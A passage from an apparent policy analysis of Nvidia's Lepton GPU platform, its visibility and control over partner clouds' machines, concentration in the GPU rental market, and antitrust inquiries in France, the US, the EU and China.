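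Lepton has had at least some real use. Nvidia features Prima Mente, a neuroscience company that used the platform to build Pleiades, an AI model of chemical changes to human DNA. But one customer chosen by Nvidia is weak evidence of wider success. Nvidia is normally quick to publicize large numbers, so it would probably have said so by now if Lepton had attracted many developers.

In June 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Jia had left Nvidia and that Lepton had not met Huang's expectations. According to Open Source For You's *Caffe Creator Quits NVIDIA Over Open Source Dispute*, neither Nvidia nor Jia had commented. 凤凰网's *曝贾扬清离开英伟达！公司去年48亿卖身* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, makes clear that SemiAnalysis was guessing when it linked his departure to Lepton's failure. Jia now advises Hyperbolic, a GPU cloud company, on subjects including GPU marketplaces and running work on several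 clouds, so he evidently still thinks the idea behind Lepton is worth pursuing.

虎嗅网's *创始人贾扬清从英伟达离职，英伟达收购LeptonAI仅一年即决裂* (2026), another Chinese article, goes further and says Lepton had largely stopped serving outsiders by mid-2025. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's record, because Nvidia only opened early access in June 2025 and was still maintaining instructions for customers more than a year later. The claim may refer to the start-up's original rental service, or it may mean that Nvidia accepted few new customers. Lepton does not seem to have shut down, but it probably has far fewer users than Nvidia hoped.

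### Why there was so little to buy

The GPU shortage is part of the explanation. By September 2026, when Nanos and colleagues found almost no GPUs left to rent, neoclouds had few idle machines to list and could find customers without a marketplace. But the shortage doesn't explain Lepton's first months. In 2025, some smaller GPU clouds were struggling to find any customers, so they should have been eager to list their capacity.

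Technical problems may have mattered more at that stage. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by Open Source For You, Nvidia had engineers changing the interface while "multi-tenancy" remained unsolved. Multi-tenancy means letting several customers share the same hardware without seeing each other's data or slowing each other down. A provider renting out a few spare GPUs for a few hours has to be sure that the renter can't reach its other customers. BYOC largely avoids the problem because the customer already controls the whole server. If SemiAnalysis is right, this would help explain why Nvidia delivered BYOC and not the marketplace.

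SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had promised to make Lepton's core software open source by 2026 and then changed its mind. Open-source software would have let cloud companies inspect, adapt and run the platform themselves, so neoclouds worried about depending on Nvidia would have had less reason to avoid it. The evidence for the promise is second-hand, and Nvidia has not explained its decision.

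Developers may also need such a platform less than they did in 2025. 虎嗅网 argues that AI coding tools can now write the configuration files and scripts needed to run software on a new cloud, which is much of the work Lepton was meant to save. This is plausible for a small team with a simple job, but less convincing for companies with many servers, because they still need something to detect faulty GPUs and divide machines between teams. Even these companies can use Kubernetes and other open-source tools instead of Lepton.

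### The neoclouds' difficult choice

Lepton worried the neoclouds that were supposed to supply it. The Information reported in 2025 that Nvidia executives had told neoclouds they could offer their servers to Lepton's customers, which left the neoclouds with a "difficult choice". Lepton could bring them developers who had never heard of them, but it would also place Nvidia, their most important supplier, between them and their customers, and make it easier for those customers to compare prices and leave.

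The offer is more attractive to a neocloud with more idle machines. If a neocloud rents out 70 percent of its GPU-hours and listing the rest would raise this to 80 percent, it would gain as long as competition on the platform lowered its average price by less than 12.5 percent. A neocloud that already rents out 95 percent can add at most 5 percentage points, so a price drop of more than 5 percent would leave it worse off. Long contracts would protect some of its income until they came up for renewal. A little-known neocloud with idle machines has much more reason to join than CoreWeave does.

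A neocloud also can't easily stay out if its competitors join. ABI Research predicted that support for Lepton would become a basic requirement for GPU clouds. It expected small neoclouds and telephone companies with unused GPUs to benefit at first, but said a price war could drive out the smallest providers as the market matured. The first half of this prediction has not come true so far, since Nvidia has built no busy marketplace for neoclouds to join. Lepton also did not stop GPU rents from rising through much of 2026.

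*NVIDIA in the AI Cloud* reports that Nvidia tells the neoclouds it does not compete with its partners. PYMNTS, citing The Wall Street Journal, adds that developers choose their own providers and Nvidia does not stand between them. Under BYOC, this is accurate as far as the contract goes, because the developer signs with the cloud company and pays it directly, and the company knows who its customer is. For managed groups, outsiders can't check Nvidia's claim because they don't know who signs the contract or who supplies the machines.

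Even under BYOC, where the contract is with the neocloud, developers who use Lepton start jobs, read logs and look for faults on Nvidia's platform. They may rarely open the neocloud's own website. Nvidia advertises this as a benefit because customers can keep the same workflow when they change providers. That makes it easier to leave a neocloud over its price, but a developer who stops using Lepton has to rebuild that workflow elsewhere.

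Lepton shows little sign of use, so its threat to neoclouds is mostly potential. Nvidia could still revive the marketplace if falling demand leaves neoclouds with more idle GPUs, because they would then need customers more and be less able to refuse. According to The Information, Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, which may give it a better way to reach developers than Lepton ever did. Developers already go to Hugging Face to find models, and many then need a GPU to run one.

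## What can Nvidia see and shut off in its partners' clouds?

What Nvidia can see and stop in a partner's cloud depends on its connection to the machines. It may rent them itself, manage a customer's work on them through Lepton, receive measurements through its monitoring software, or have no connection after the sale. It can turn off machines it rents but has no known way to turn off machines it only sold.

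### Busy, rented by whom, and doing what

The easiest thing to learn about a GPU is whether it is busy. The chip measures its temperature, power use and utilization (the share of time it spends working), and software can send these readings to anyone. These readings can look much the same whether the customer is a hospital or a criminal group.

Finding out who rents the GPU requires the cloud company's account records, and even these may list only a hyperscaler that rents it for its own customer.

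The hardest thing to learn is what the GPU computes. The observer has to see the program, its data or its output, or trust what the customer says. Measurements offer some clues. Thousands of GPUs that work in step for weeks are probably training a large model, while a load that rises and falls with the working day suggests inference. Neither pattern would show what the model is used for, such as writing malware.

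### Capacity that Nvidia rents

Nvidia has the most access to clusters where it is the customer. It says its DGX Cloud fleet has "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", which is probably a few percent of the world's AI computing power. *Requirements for AI Clouds* sets out what partners must provide when they supply this capacity.

In version 2.2, from April 2026, Nvidia requires partners to deliver telemetry, the measurements and logs that machines send automatically. It prefers a standard format and a delay of no more than 120 seconds. The telemetry covers the network between the GPUs, the connections to the outside world and the management network operators use to control the machines. Nvidia gives each partner the exact list of measurements in a separate document.

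The logs include "flow logs" for all traffic into and out of the cluster's private network. A flow log normally records which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, but not the content. Nvidia could use it to notice, for example, that a server had sent 500 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address overnight.

The partner must also keep a record of every server and let Nvidia's software query those records. Each record lists the server's permanent identifier, hardware type, number of GPUs, region, account, project and health, and whether it is on and in use. Nvidia must also be able to look up the serial numbers of the GPUs and other parts, although a partner may provide codes that never change instead of the real numbers. With the real numbers, Nvidia could in principle match a chip in the cluster to its own sales records.

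Nvidia gets control as well as information. Through software, it must be able to create and delete servers, change network settings, manage user accounts, and restart machines or switch them on and off. It can block traffic using lists of addresses linked to security threats or embargoed countries. A private link to Nvidia's corporate network carries what the document calls "internal Command & Control and admin access". Nvidia can also see which user created, renamed or deleted which files.

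In version 2.4, from September 2026, Nvidia began requiring partners to deliver 99.95 percent of telemetry records within the 120 seconds and to break down storage activity by individual job where possible. But partners now have to keep the text output of each server's console for only one day, down from a month.

Any company renting thousands of GPUs would want most of this, since it has to find faulty machines and restart them. The requirements also don't let Nvidia see the partner's other customers. Version 2.4 requires that no tenant, or cloud customer, be able to observe another, and Nvidia is a tenant here. If a neocloud has 50,000 GPUs and rents 5,000 of them to Nvidia, Nvidia can watch and control those 5,000.

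Nvidia presumably loses this access if the cloud company uses its right to sell the capacity to another customer. Under the requirements, partners must wipe disks and memory and reset the firmware between tenants.

### Do the requirements apply to every partner?

The initial version was less clear about this. In version 2.1, from February 2026, Nvidia introduced the document as "standards and expectations" for Nvidia Cloud Partners that operate Nvidia-based AI clouds. Read alone, that description would cover every partner's entire cloud, and readers could infer that Nvidia receives live telemetry from all of them.

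The details already pointed to a narrower purpose. Partners had to meet the service levels "to be considered for offtake", meaning for Nvidia to rent their capacity, and had to send the telemetry to DGX Cloud. Six weeks later, version 2.2 made this explicit by setting requirements for partners "delivering GPU capacity to NVIDIA" and offering the list to the rest of the industry as a reference. Version 2.4 keeps this wording.

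The change was probably a clarification rather than a retreat, because the telemetry requirements stayed nearly the same. Version 2.2 added flow logs to the main list, but version 2.1 already included traffic logs in its section on Kubernetes. Where Nvidia has no clear test for a requirement, partners grade themselves and then go through a review.

The requirements could still affect other customers indirectly, because Nvidia wants partners to offer these capabilities to all customers instead of building them only for Nvidia. Another customer could then receive telemetry about its own machines, but Nvidia would not receive a copy. But a partner with such a system could later send the data to Nvidia without much new engineering. The main obstacles would be the partner's contracts with customers and the customers' privacy.

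### The Nvidia Cloud Agreement

When Nvidia passes rented capacity on to customers through DGX Cloud, it also has a contract with them. Its Cloud Agreement sets the rules for DGX Cloud and its other cloud services (Nvidia, 2025).

Customers may not use these services to break the law, spread malware, send spam, mine cryptocurrency or promote violence. They also may not develop products that compete with Nvidia's service. They need a separate agreement for uses in which a failure could injure people, such as medical, military or self-driving systems. The export rules bar them from serving embargoed countries, military-intelligence users, or anyone they have reason to know is developing weapons of mass destruction. The agreement does not limit the size or capability of the AI models customers train.

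Nvidia can terminate the agreement in writing if the customer seriously breaches it or takes legal action against Nvidia over the service. It can also terminate to comply with the law or with its own contracts with service providers. If a breach can be fixed, the customer has 30 days to fix it, or five if it owes money. But Nvidia can suspend access at any time for the same reasons, and may tell the customer afterward. It can suspend a free service or an early-access version without a reason.

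A customer suspended from DGX Cloud cannot use the GPUs, because it reaches them only through Nvidia's service. It has no rental contract of its own with the cloud company that runs them.

The agreement also allows Nvidia to investigate misuse and report it to the police, regulators or other authorities, but Nvidia does not promise to look for it. The service may collect settings, usage data, error logs and a list of the installed applications that customers use with it. Nvidia can learn from this who the customer is and how heavily it uses the service, but usually not what its model is for. Nvidia may look at the customer's files and data only to provide the service, unless the terms for a particular service say otherwise.

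Under the terms for DGX Cloud trials, Nvidia does monitor jobs, uploaded data and logs for support, security and product improvement. This is the closest Nvidia comes to knowing what a GPU computes, but it applies only to companies testing the service, and Nvidia tells them not to upload sensitive data.

The agreement can also cover work on machines that Nvidia neither owns nor rents. The Cloud Functions service, for example, runs customers' programs on computers supplied by Nvidia, another cloud company or the customer. Nvidia (2025) says in the service's terms that it collects a program's logs, its GPU time and how many times it runs, and links them to the customer's company account. Customers can delete the logs.

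### Machines connected to Lepton

The Cloud Agreement probably governs Lepton too, although it does not mention Lepton by name. It covers platforms that Nvidia offers as a service, such as DGX Cloud and Omniverse Cloud. Lepton fits that description and has "DGX Cloud" in its name. But the specific terms for DGX Cloud describe a subscription for each server, which does not fit customers who bring their own machines. Nvidia may also show Lepton users separate terms when they sign up.

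If the agreement does apply, Lepton customers may have little protection against suspension, because the platform may still be in early access.

Nvidia could learn more through Lepton than through hardware measurements. Customers start their work through Lepton, so Nvidia's systems handle information about which account runs which software on which machine. According to Nvidia, administrators also use their workspace to connect their software registries and set usage limits. File names and logs often reveal a job's purpose, although a careful customer could choose vague names and keep its logs elsewhere.

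Suspension would stop Lepton's management software but not a customer's own machines. Nvidia's *Introduction to BYOC* lists control over the physical infrastructure as an advantage of connecting them. A suspended customer would presumably lose access to the Lepton website and could no longer start jobs through it. Nvidia could probably also end jobs that were already running, because the programs Lepton installs start and stop containers on the server, but the Cloud Agreement does not specify whether Nvidia would do so.

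The customer could then log in to the server directly, remove Lepton's programs and start the same containers another way. Suppose a start-up has connected 64 H100s, which it rents from a neocloud at $3 an hour each. If Nvidia suspended the start-up's Lepton account, the start-up would still have the GPUs, which only the neocloud could take away, and the neocloud would still charge it $192 an hour. A small team might be working again the same day, but a company that serves a model to the public through Lepton could be offline for longer while it moved the model elsewhere.

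In managed node groups, by contrast, a suspended customer may have no other way to reach the machines. If Nvidia also rents them, it has much the same control over them as it has over the rest of DGX Cloud.

### Optional monitoring software

Nvidia also offers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) dates its general release to May 2026. Lambda and IREN tested it before the release.

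An administrator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. Nvidia built the agent on GPUd, the health-checking software from Lepton AI, so it now uses part of that acquisition in a product that has little to do with a GPU marketplace (Nvidia, 2026). The agent measures the GPUs' power use, temperature, speed, utilization, memory and errors. It also checks the processor, disks and network, and records which versions of Nvidia's driver and CUDA the server uses. It sends the results to a service that Nvidia hosts, and the customer sees them on a dashboard. The service keeps the data for 365 days unless the customer changes this.

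Using the service is voluntary. According to Nvidia's *Usage* page for the agent, an administrator enrolls each server with a secret token and can stop the server from sending data with one command. The agent can save its measurements to local files without sending them to Nvidia. It can't change settings or stop jobs. Its source code is public, so customers can check what it collects.

Who installs the agent affects what Nvidia learns. If a neocloud enrolls its servers, the data is tied to the neocloud's account and does not identify its customers unless the neocloud adds labels that do. Customers can also install the agent on machines they rent, which ties the data to their own accounts. In either case, Nvidia can tell that the GPUs are busy but not what they compute. Nvidia has not said how many GPUs are enrolled, and a company with something to hide could leave its machines out.

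The service also checks whether a GPU is genuine and has unaltered firmware. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. Daily or on request, Nvidia's servers compare the result with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older H100 and H200. A pass does not show whether the customer is using the chip legally.

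### Checking where a chip is

Before the release, Nvidia also developed a way to estimate where a GPU is. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, reports that the software measures the communication delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. The method is reportedly about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address.

The method works because signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore messages the GPU and gets a reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the GPU is within 200 kilometers of the server and cannot be in China. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the GPU could be up to 4,000 kilometers away or nearby on a slow network. The reply must also come from the GPU itself and not from another computer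 placed near the server. This is probably why the software uses the GPU's confidential-computing features, which allow a chip to prove its identity.

It is unclear whether customers can use this check today. TechSpot describes a dashboard that shows the physical location of GPUs, but Nvidia's release announcement does not mention estimating location from delays. In Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, location is a label called a "compute zone", which starts as "Unassigned" and is filled in by the customer. An operator could label a server in Malaysia as being in Texas, so the label would be of little use under a law requiring location checks.

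### Nvidia's position on remote shut-off

Nvidia told the press that its GPUs have no feature that would allow Nvidia or anyone else to disable them remotely, and that "there is no kill switch" (Wccftech). In its announcement of the monitoring service, Nvidia also ruled out tracking hardware and backdoors.

These statements are about the chips, so they are consistent with Nvidia's control over the clusters it rents. Nvidia turns off a server in those clusters with the cloud company's controls, much as any large customer could, so it does not need a hidden function in the GPU.

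Nvidia has a commercial reason to deny having a kill switch, since foreign buyers would hesitate to depend on chips that an American company could disable. It has the same reason not to build one, because the discovery of a secret switch would badly hurt its sales. The denial is therefore plausible, but outsiders can't fully verify it, because even though they can read the monitoring agent's source code, they can't inspect all of the chip's design and firmware.

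### Ordinary partner capacity

Nvidia knows little about how customers use a partner's machines if it does not rent them itself and the partner uses neither Lepton nor Fleet Intelligence. It knows what it sold, although a server maker may have handled the final sale. It learns a little more when the partner asks for technical help or returns a faulty part. Its license terms also let it request a monthly report on the use of certain software.

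Nvidia probably learns more from its financing deals. To calculate what it owes under a capacity commitment, or is owed in shared revenue, it presumably needs to know how much capacity the neocloud has sold and how much revenue the neocloud has earned. From those totals Nvidia could tell how busy a data center is, but not who the customers are or what work they are doing.

Nvidia has no known way to stop a job on these machines directly. It can refuse to supply more chips, withdraw engineering help or enforce its software licenses in court. These measures could badly hurt a neocloud over several months, but they would not immediately cut off one of its customers.

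If someone rented 1,000 H100s from a neocloud to develop malware, Nvidia would probably not notice. It might not be able to see the GPUs at all, and if it could, they would look like any other busy cluster. If the police told Nvidia about the customer, Nvidia could ask the neocloud to shut off the machines, which the neocloud could do within minutes. The neocloud would have good reason to listen to its main supplier, but the police could also have gone to the neocloud directly.

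### The four cases compared

| Capacity | What Nvidia sees | What Nvidia can stop | Contract or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented by Nvidia | Whether each server is in use, its hardware, network traffic records and file changes; the customer's identity if Nvidia passes the capacity on; the work itself if it is Nvidia's own or part of a DGX Cloud trial | Servers, user accounts and DGX Cloud customers' access | Rental contract based on *Requirements for AI Clouds*; Cloud Agreement for DGX Cloud customers |
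| Connected to Lepton by the customer | The account, the machines and their health, and information about jobs, which may suggest their purpose | Access to Lepton and probably jobs running through it, but not the machine | Lepton's programs on the server; probably the Cloud Agreement |
| Monitored with Fleet Intelligence | Utilization, power, errors and firmware integrity; the account that enrolled the machine, which may not be the renter's | Nothing on the machine | Agent that the operator or renter installs and can disconnect |
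| None of these | Sales and support records, some software reports, and probably totals from financing deals | No running work; only future chips, help and software licenses | Sales, license and financing contracts |

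## Does Nvidia's role concentrate the GPU rental market again?

A market is concentrated when a few companies control most of it. GPU rental can be concentrated at three levels: the sale of chips to cloud companies, the rental of GPUs to developers, and routing, meaning the services developers use to find and manage GPUs at different clouds. Nvidia dominates chip sales. In rental, its support for neoclouds has probably given developers more sellers to choose from than they would otherwise have. In routing, Lepton has attracted too little use to change much.

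### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Ten clouds with 10 percent each score

10 × 10² = 1,000.

The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

Suppose that four of the ten clouds join a platform that sets their prices and decides which customers they serve. They no longer compete with each other, so they count as one seller with 40 percent of the market, and the score rises to

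40² + 6 × 10² = 2,200.

The higher score applies only if the platform sets the terms. If it only lists machines, and each cloud still chooses its own prices and customers, the four remain competitors and the score stays at 1,000. Such a platform could lower prices by making them easier to compare. Lepton is closer to this second case, because customers who bring their own compute agree on a price directly with the cloud company.

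If one supplier has 90 percent of chip sales, the chip market scores at least 90² = 8,100, no matter how the other suppliers divide the rest. Nvidia's share depends on which chips are counted. The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* puts it at "well over 70%" of sales of AI accelerators, the chips that neoclouds buy, so that market scores at least 4,900. In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal give AMD 7 percent and Intel 1 percent of a market for chips used in tasks such as video games and running smaller AI models. If Nvidia has the rest, that market scores about 8,500.

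The rental market's concentration index is unknown because nobody publishes reliable market shares. Ownership of computing power is only a rough guide, since much of that power is not for rent. On Epoch AI's figures, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together would have added at least about 1,010 points to an index based on ownership at the end of 2025, compared with about 790 in early 2024. Both numbers assume the five companies were equal in size, which gives the lowest possible total. Ownership may therefore have become more concentrated even as hundreds of small GPU clouds opened.

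The levels can also move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical rental market, four hyperscalers have 20 percent each and 20 neoclouds have 1 percent each. The hyperscalers buy 70 percent of their chips from Nvidia and design the rest themselves, while the neoclouds buy only from Nvidia. Nvidia then helps the neoclouds double their shares to 2 percent each, and each hyperscaler's share falls to 15 percent.

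| | Before Nvidia's help | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rental market's score | 1,620 | 980 |
| Nvidia's share of the chips | 76 percent | 82 percent |

The GPU rental market has become less concentrated, while chip supply has become more concentrated. If all 20 neoclouds then rented out their GPUs through one platform that set their prices, the rental market's concentration score would rise to 2,500, well above its starting level.

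### How Nvidia could harm competition

A large market share is not in itself illegal in the United States or the European Union. An authority has to show that a company used its position to shut out rivals or exploit customers. Nvidia could do this to neoclouds, or through them, in several ways.

Nvidia could deliver scarce chips sooner to clouds that buy nothing from its rivals. The public evidence that it does so is mostly second-hand accounts and CoreWeave's repeated early deliveries. To prove it, a competition authority would have to compare clouds that ordered the same chips at the same time and had data centers equally ready to install them. If those that also bought AMD chips consistently waited longer, Nvidia would have to explain why. Nvidia's internal messages would also help, because a single late delivery can have many innocent causes. Crusoe, a neocloud, is one public case that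 points the other way. It said in June 2025 that it planned to buy about $400 million of AMD chips, and Nvidia still took part in its funding round that October.

Nvidia could make buyers take its networking equipment or software along with its GPUs, a practice called tying. In a shortage, it could do this by promising faster delivery, without refusing to sell to anyone. Suppose the network for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs costs $60 million, and choosing another company's network would delay the GPUs by three months. At $3 per GPU-hour, the neocloud would lose about $65 million in rent, more than it would save even if the rival gave it the network for free.

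An authority would look for offers or emails in which the number of GPUs or their delivery date depended on what else the customer bought. Nvidia could reply that clusters run faster with its own network, so the authority would also need to test whether other networks perform as well. Nvidia requires its own networking equipment in some partners' GB300 clusters, but that is a technical standard for one kind of cluster and is weak evidence of how Nvidia divides up scarce chips.

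Nvidia probably knows from its financing deals how full some neoclouds' data centers are, and it can see through Lepton which machines developers connect. It could use this information to approach a neocloud's customers or undercut the neocloud's prices. To prove misuse, a competition authority would have to show that the data reached people who ran a competing service and that they acted on it. For now Nvidia has little reason to use the data this way, since it seems to use DGX Cloud mainly for its own researchers. That would change if it revived the Lepton marketplace.

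**Influence through minority stakes.** Nvidia owns shares in several competing neoclouds. It has less reason than an ordinary investor to want them to stop undercutting each other, because it earns far more from selling chips than from these stakes. If rents rose, developers would rent fewer hours and neoclouds would need fewer chips. The more plausible worry is that Nvidia could use its influence to keep neoclouds from buying AMD chips. A competition authority would look for veto rights, or for board minutes showing that a neocloud turned down a cheaper rival chip to avoid upsetting Nvidia.

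Financing contracts, such as the one that keeps most rival AI systems out of OpenAI's Ohio campus, may matter more than votes. LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported in August that Nvidia risked an antitrust lawsuit over the financing schemes that help neoclouds buy its chips.

### France

No competition authority is known to have made a final finding against Nvidia over its dealings with cloud companies. France's Autorité de la concurrence seems closest to bringing charges. It raided Nvidia's French offices in September 2023 during a wider inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company.

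In mid-2024 the authority published an opinion on competition in generative AI. The first risk it discussed was abuse by chip suppliers, according to heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance*. SiliconANGLE (2024) lists the potential abuses it named as price fixing, limits on production, unfair contract terms and discrimination. The authority also raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investment in CoreWeave. Such an opinion describes risks in a market and is not a finding that a company broke the law.

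The Next Web reports that the case against Nvidia also centers on its investments in cloud companies. Regulators worry that stakes in companies such as CoreWeave could increase Nvidia's advantage in an already concentrated market. Nvidia has said that it follows competition rules and competes on the merits of its technology.

On July 9, 2026, the authority's head of investigations, Umberto Berkani, told reporters that the investigation was nearing its end. His staff must then decide whether to issue a statement of objections, the formal accusation that Nvidia could contest in writing and at a hearing. A separate panel would rule on the case, often a year or more later. The end of the investigation does not necessarily mean Nvidia will face penalties, according to Reuters' *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*. The maximum fine is 10 percent of worldwide annual revenue,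 or about $41 billion if Nvidia's revenue this fiscal year matches analysts' forecasts. The authority could instead order changes in Nvidia's conduct or accept binding promises from Nvidia.

Looking beyond Nvidia, Autorité de la concurrence (2026) warns in its latest annual report that a few companies' control of resources such as computing power and cloud infrastructure could have a lasting effect on markets. On December 4 it helped host a meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris (Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

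### The United States

The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia for possible antitrust violations since 2024, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*. The investigation began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. Stan (2026) explains in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that it covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and how it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers.

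For neoclouds, the most important question is whether Nvidia tied chip supply to other purchases. Officials want to know whether it offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of reporting by Reuters. This suggests that officials find the theory plausible enough to pursue, but outsiders can't tell from it whether they have found any such offers.

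The department is also examining the $20 billion Groq deal, in which Nvidia licensed the company's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying it. An ordinary acquisition of that size would have needed a merger review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, reports that investigators have sent Nvidia a formal request for information. They could seek fines but are unlikely to try to undo the deal. The case would be hard to win because Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, so Nvidia did not formally take control of it. Nvidia has called the deal an example of the American system rewarding entrepreneurs. But neoclouds that might have bought Groq's chips as an alternative to Nvidia's now have a much weaker independent supplier.

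Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face matters mainly because Nvidia could use the site to steer developers to certain clouds or chips. Stan reports that officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. More than 18 million developers use Hugging Face, according to 方 (2026) in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*. Steering even a small share of them could give Nvidia far more influence over where developers rent GPUs than Lepton has. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips and clouds, but it could break these promises unless an authority makes them binding.

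As of late October, the Justice Department had not challenged the purchase or publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. The department has also looked at two earlier purchases, Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software divides computing work among machines. Seyfferth (2026), in *Semafor*, cites a November report that the antitrust investigation was still under way, alongside two other department matters that could involve Nvidia.

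### The European Commission and China

The European Commission has cleared one relevant deal, Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up. It concluded that the purchase raised no competition concerns in the European Economic Area, EU Reporter reports. Run:ai earned too little for the sale to need EU or Italian approval, but Italy's competition authority can "call in" smaller deals that may harm competition. It did so here and referred the case to the Commission. The decision was about one small software company, so it does not settle whether Nvidia's chip sales or its investments in neoclouds are lawful.

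Nvidia still sued to annul the Commission's decision of October 31, 2024 to accept the case from Italy, according to EUR-Lex. It relies partly on a September 2024 judgment that limited the Commission's power to review small deals. Weil's *Catch me if you can* notes that Run:ai was the first case the Commission had accepted from a national authority since that judgment. Nvidia has since told EU judges that the review was an "unlawful attempt" to expand the Commission's powers, according to MLex's *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*.

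The lawsuit could matter more than the original deal because, if Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review purchases of start-ups with little revenue before they go through. Nvidia has acquired much of its cloud software by buying such start-ups, including Lepton AI.

China's market regulator opened an investigation in December 2024 into Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, the company behind its InfiniBand networking business. China had approved the purchase on several conditions, including that Nvidia would not force Chinese customers to buy GPUs and network equipment together. In September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antimonopoly law, and said it would continue investigating. This goes further than the French or American inquiries, but the regulator gave few details and made the announcement during trade talks with the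 United States, so the finding is a poor guide to how Nvidia treats neoclouds elsewhere.

### The case for Nvidia

Without Nvidia's support for neoclouds such as CoreWeave, developers would probably have fewer places to rent GPUs and pay higher prices. If regulators banned Nvidia from financing neoclouds, some could close or sell their data centers to a hyperscaler, which would make the rental market more concentrated.

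The benefit is smaller than you would expect from the number of neoclouds, because hyperscalers rent GPUs from neoclouds and resell the capacity to developers. In the imaginary market above, Nvidia's help reduced the rental score from 1,620 to 980. If the neoclouds then rented half of their capacity to the four hyperscalers in equal parts, each hyperscaler would again have 20 percent of sales to developers, and the score would return to 1,620.

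Competition between neoclouds also does little to hold down chip prices. If Nvidia charged $10,000 more per GPU, a neocloud that borrowed the extra money for five years at 7.5 percent would owe about $2,400 more a year, or 34 cents per hour sold if customers rent the chip 80 percent of the time. Every neocloud that buys from Nvidia would face the same increase, so none could win customers by avoiding it. The most pressure on Nvidia's prices comes from hyperscalers that compete with neoclouds and could avoid the increase by using their own chips.

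### Could neoclouds switch to other chips?

Neoclouds would depend less on Nvidia if they could rent out other companies' chips at a profit. Google's TPUs are an obvious candidate, because Anthropic and other large developers already use them. For years, most customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, but in 2026 Google announced that it would sell them to customers for use in their own data centers.

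Executives at Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave told The Information soon afterward that they had no plans to adopt TPUs in the near future. Lambda's finance chief said, "We bleed green at Lambda," referring to Nvidia's company color. Nebius's chief revenue officer, Marc Boroditsky, said that 99 percent of his company's demand is for Nvidia GPUs, and that the few who ask about TPUs have often worked at Google. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave argued that Nvidia would remain the better investment even if its share of demand fell from 99 to 90 percent.

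All three companies have taken Nvidia's money and need its chips, so they had reason to be polite about Nvidia. The 99 percent figure also comes from a company that doesn't offer TPUs, and developers who want them are more likely to ask Google. Robbins's argument is stronger for a large neocloud than for a small one. In a market of 2 million chips, 1 percent of demand is 20,000 chips, which would hardly matter to CoreWeave but could support a small specialist with few competitors.

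Google found one such specialist in Fluidstack, a newer company. Google had discussed hosting TPUs with neoclouds including CoreWeave and Crusoe in 2025, but the talks mostly failed. It then made a deal with Fluidstack to supply TPUs to Anthropic, and guaranteed billions of dollars in leases and debt for the project. Google has also arranged for an investment firm to fund a joint venture that would lease TPUs to other customers. A neocloud that wants to leave Nvidia may therefore need another rich chip supplier to replace Nvidia as guarantor, and it could become just as dependent on that supplier.

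The other hyperscalers' chips are less useful to neoclouds because Amazon and Microsoft designed theirs mainly for their own clouds. Nvidia GPUs are available from hundreds of sellers, but a developer who switches to Amazon's chips can no longer take the same software to a neocloud. A shift to hyperscalers' chips could therefore weaken Nvidia and reduce concentration in chips, yet make the rental market more concentrated.

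AMD does not have this drawback, since it sells to any cloud and has no large cloud business of its own. It has signed deals worth billions of dollars with AI laboratories and cloud operators, and 鲍 notes that AMD claims better technical performance than Nvidia. Vultr already offers AMD chips alongside Nvidia's, and TensorWave has built its service around AMD's. Crusoe, a neocloud, plans to buy AMD chips even though Nvidia is one of its investors.

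The harder problem for a neocloud that buys AMD chips is finding customers whose software runs well on them. Lenders may also doubt that it could replace those customers if they left. A large customer with a long contract would solve both problems, but most such customers can also negotiate with AMD directly. Software could eventually make the choice of chip less important. Boroditsky said he knew of several companies working on tools to let developers use different types of chips, and he expects "a lot more diversity" in the long run, as happened with ordinary processors.

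## Could governments enforce rules on AI computing through Nvidia?

Most clouds that rent out advanced AI chips depend on Nvidia for them, so a government that wants to control who uses the chips might reach most of these clouds at once with a rule that Nvidia had to enforce. Supervising every cloud directly would be a lot of work, since SemiAnalysis counts 323 of them and many are abroad.

How well this could work depends on the rule. Nvidia would have to know who a cloud's customers are to enforce a ban on renting to companies from a particular country. A ban on writing malware would require it to know what those customers compute, which it can't see on most machines.

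### Where the argument comes from

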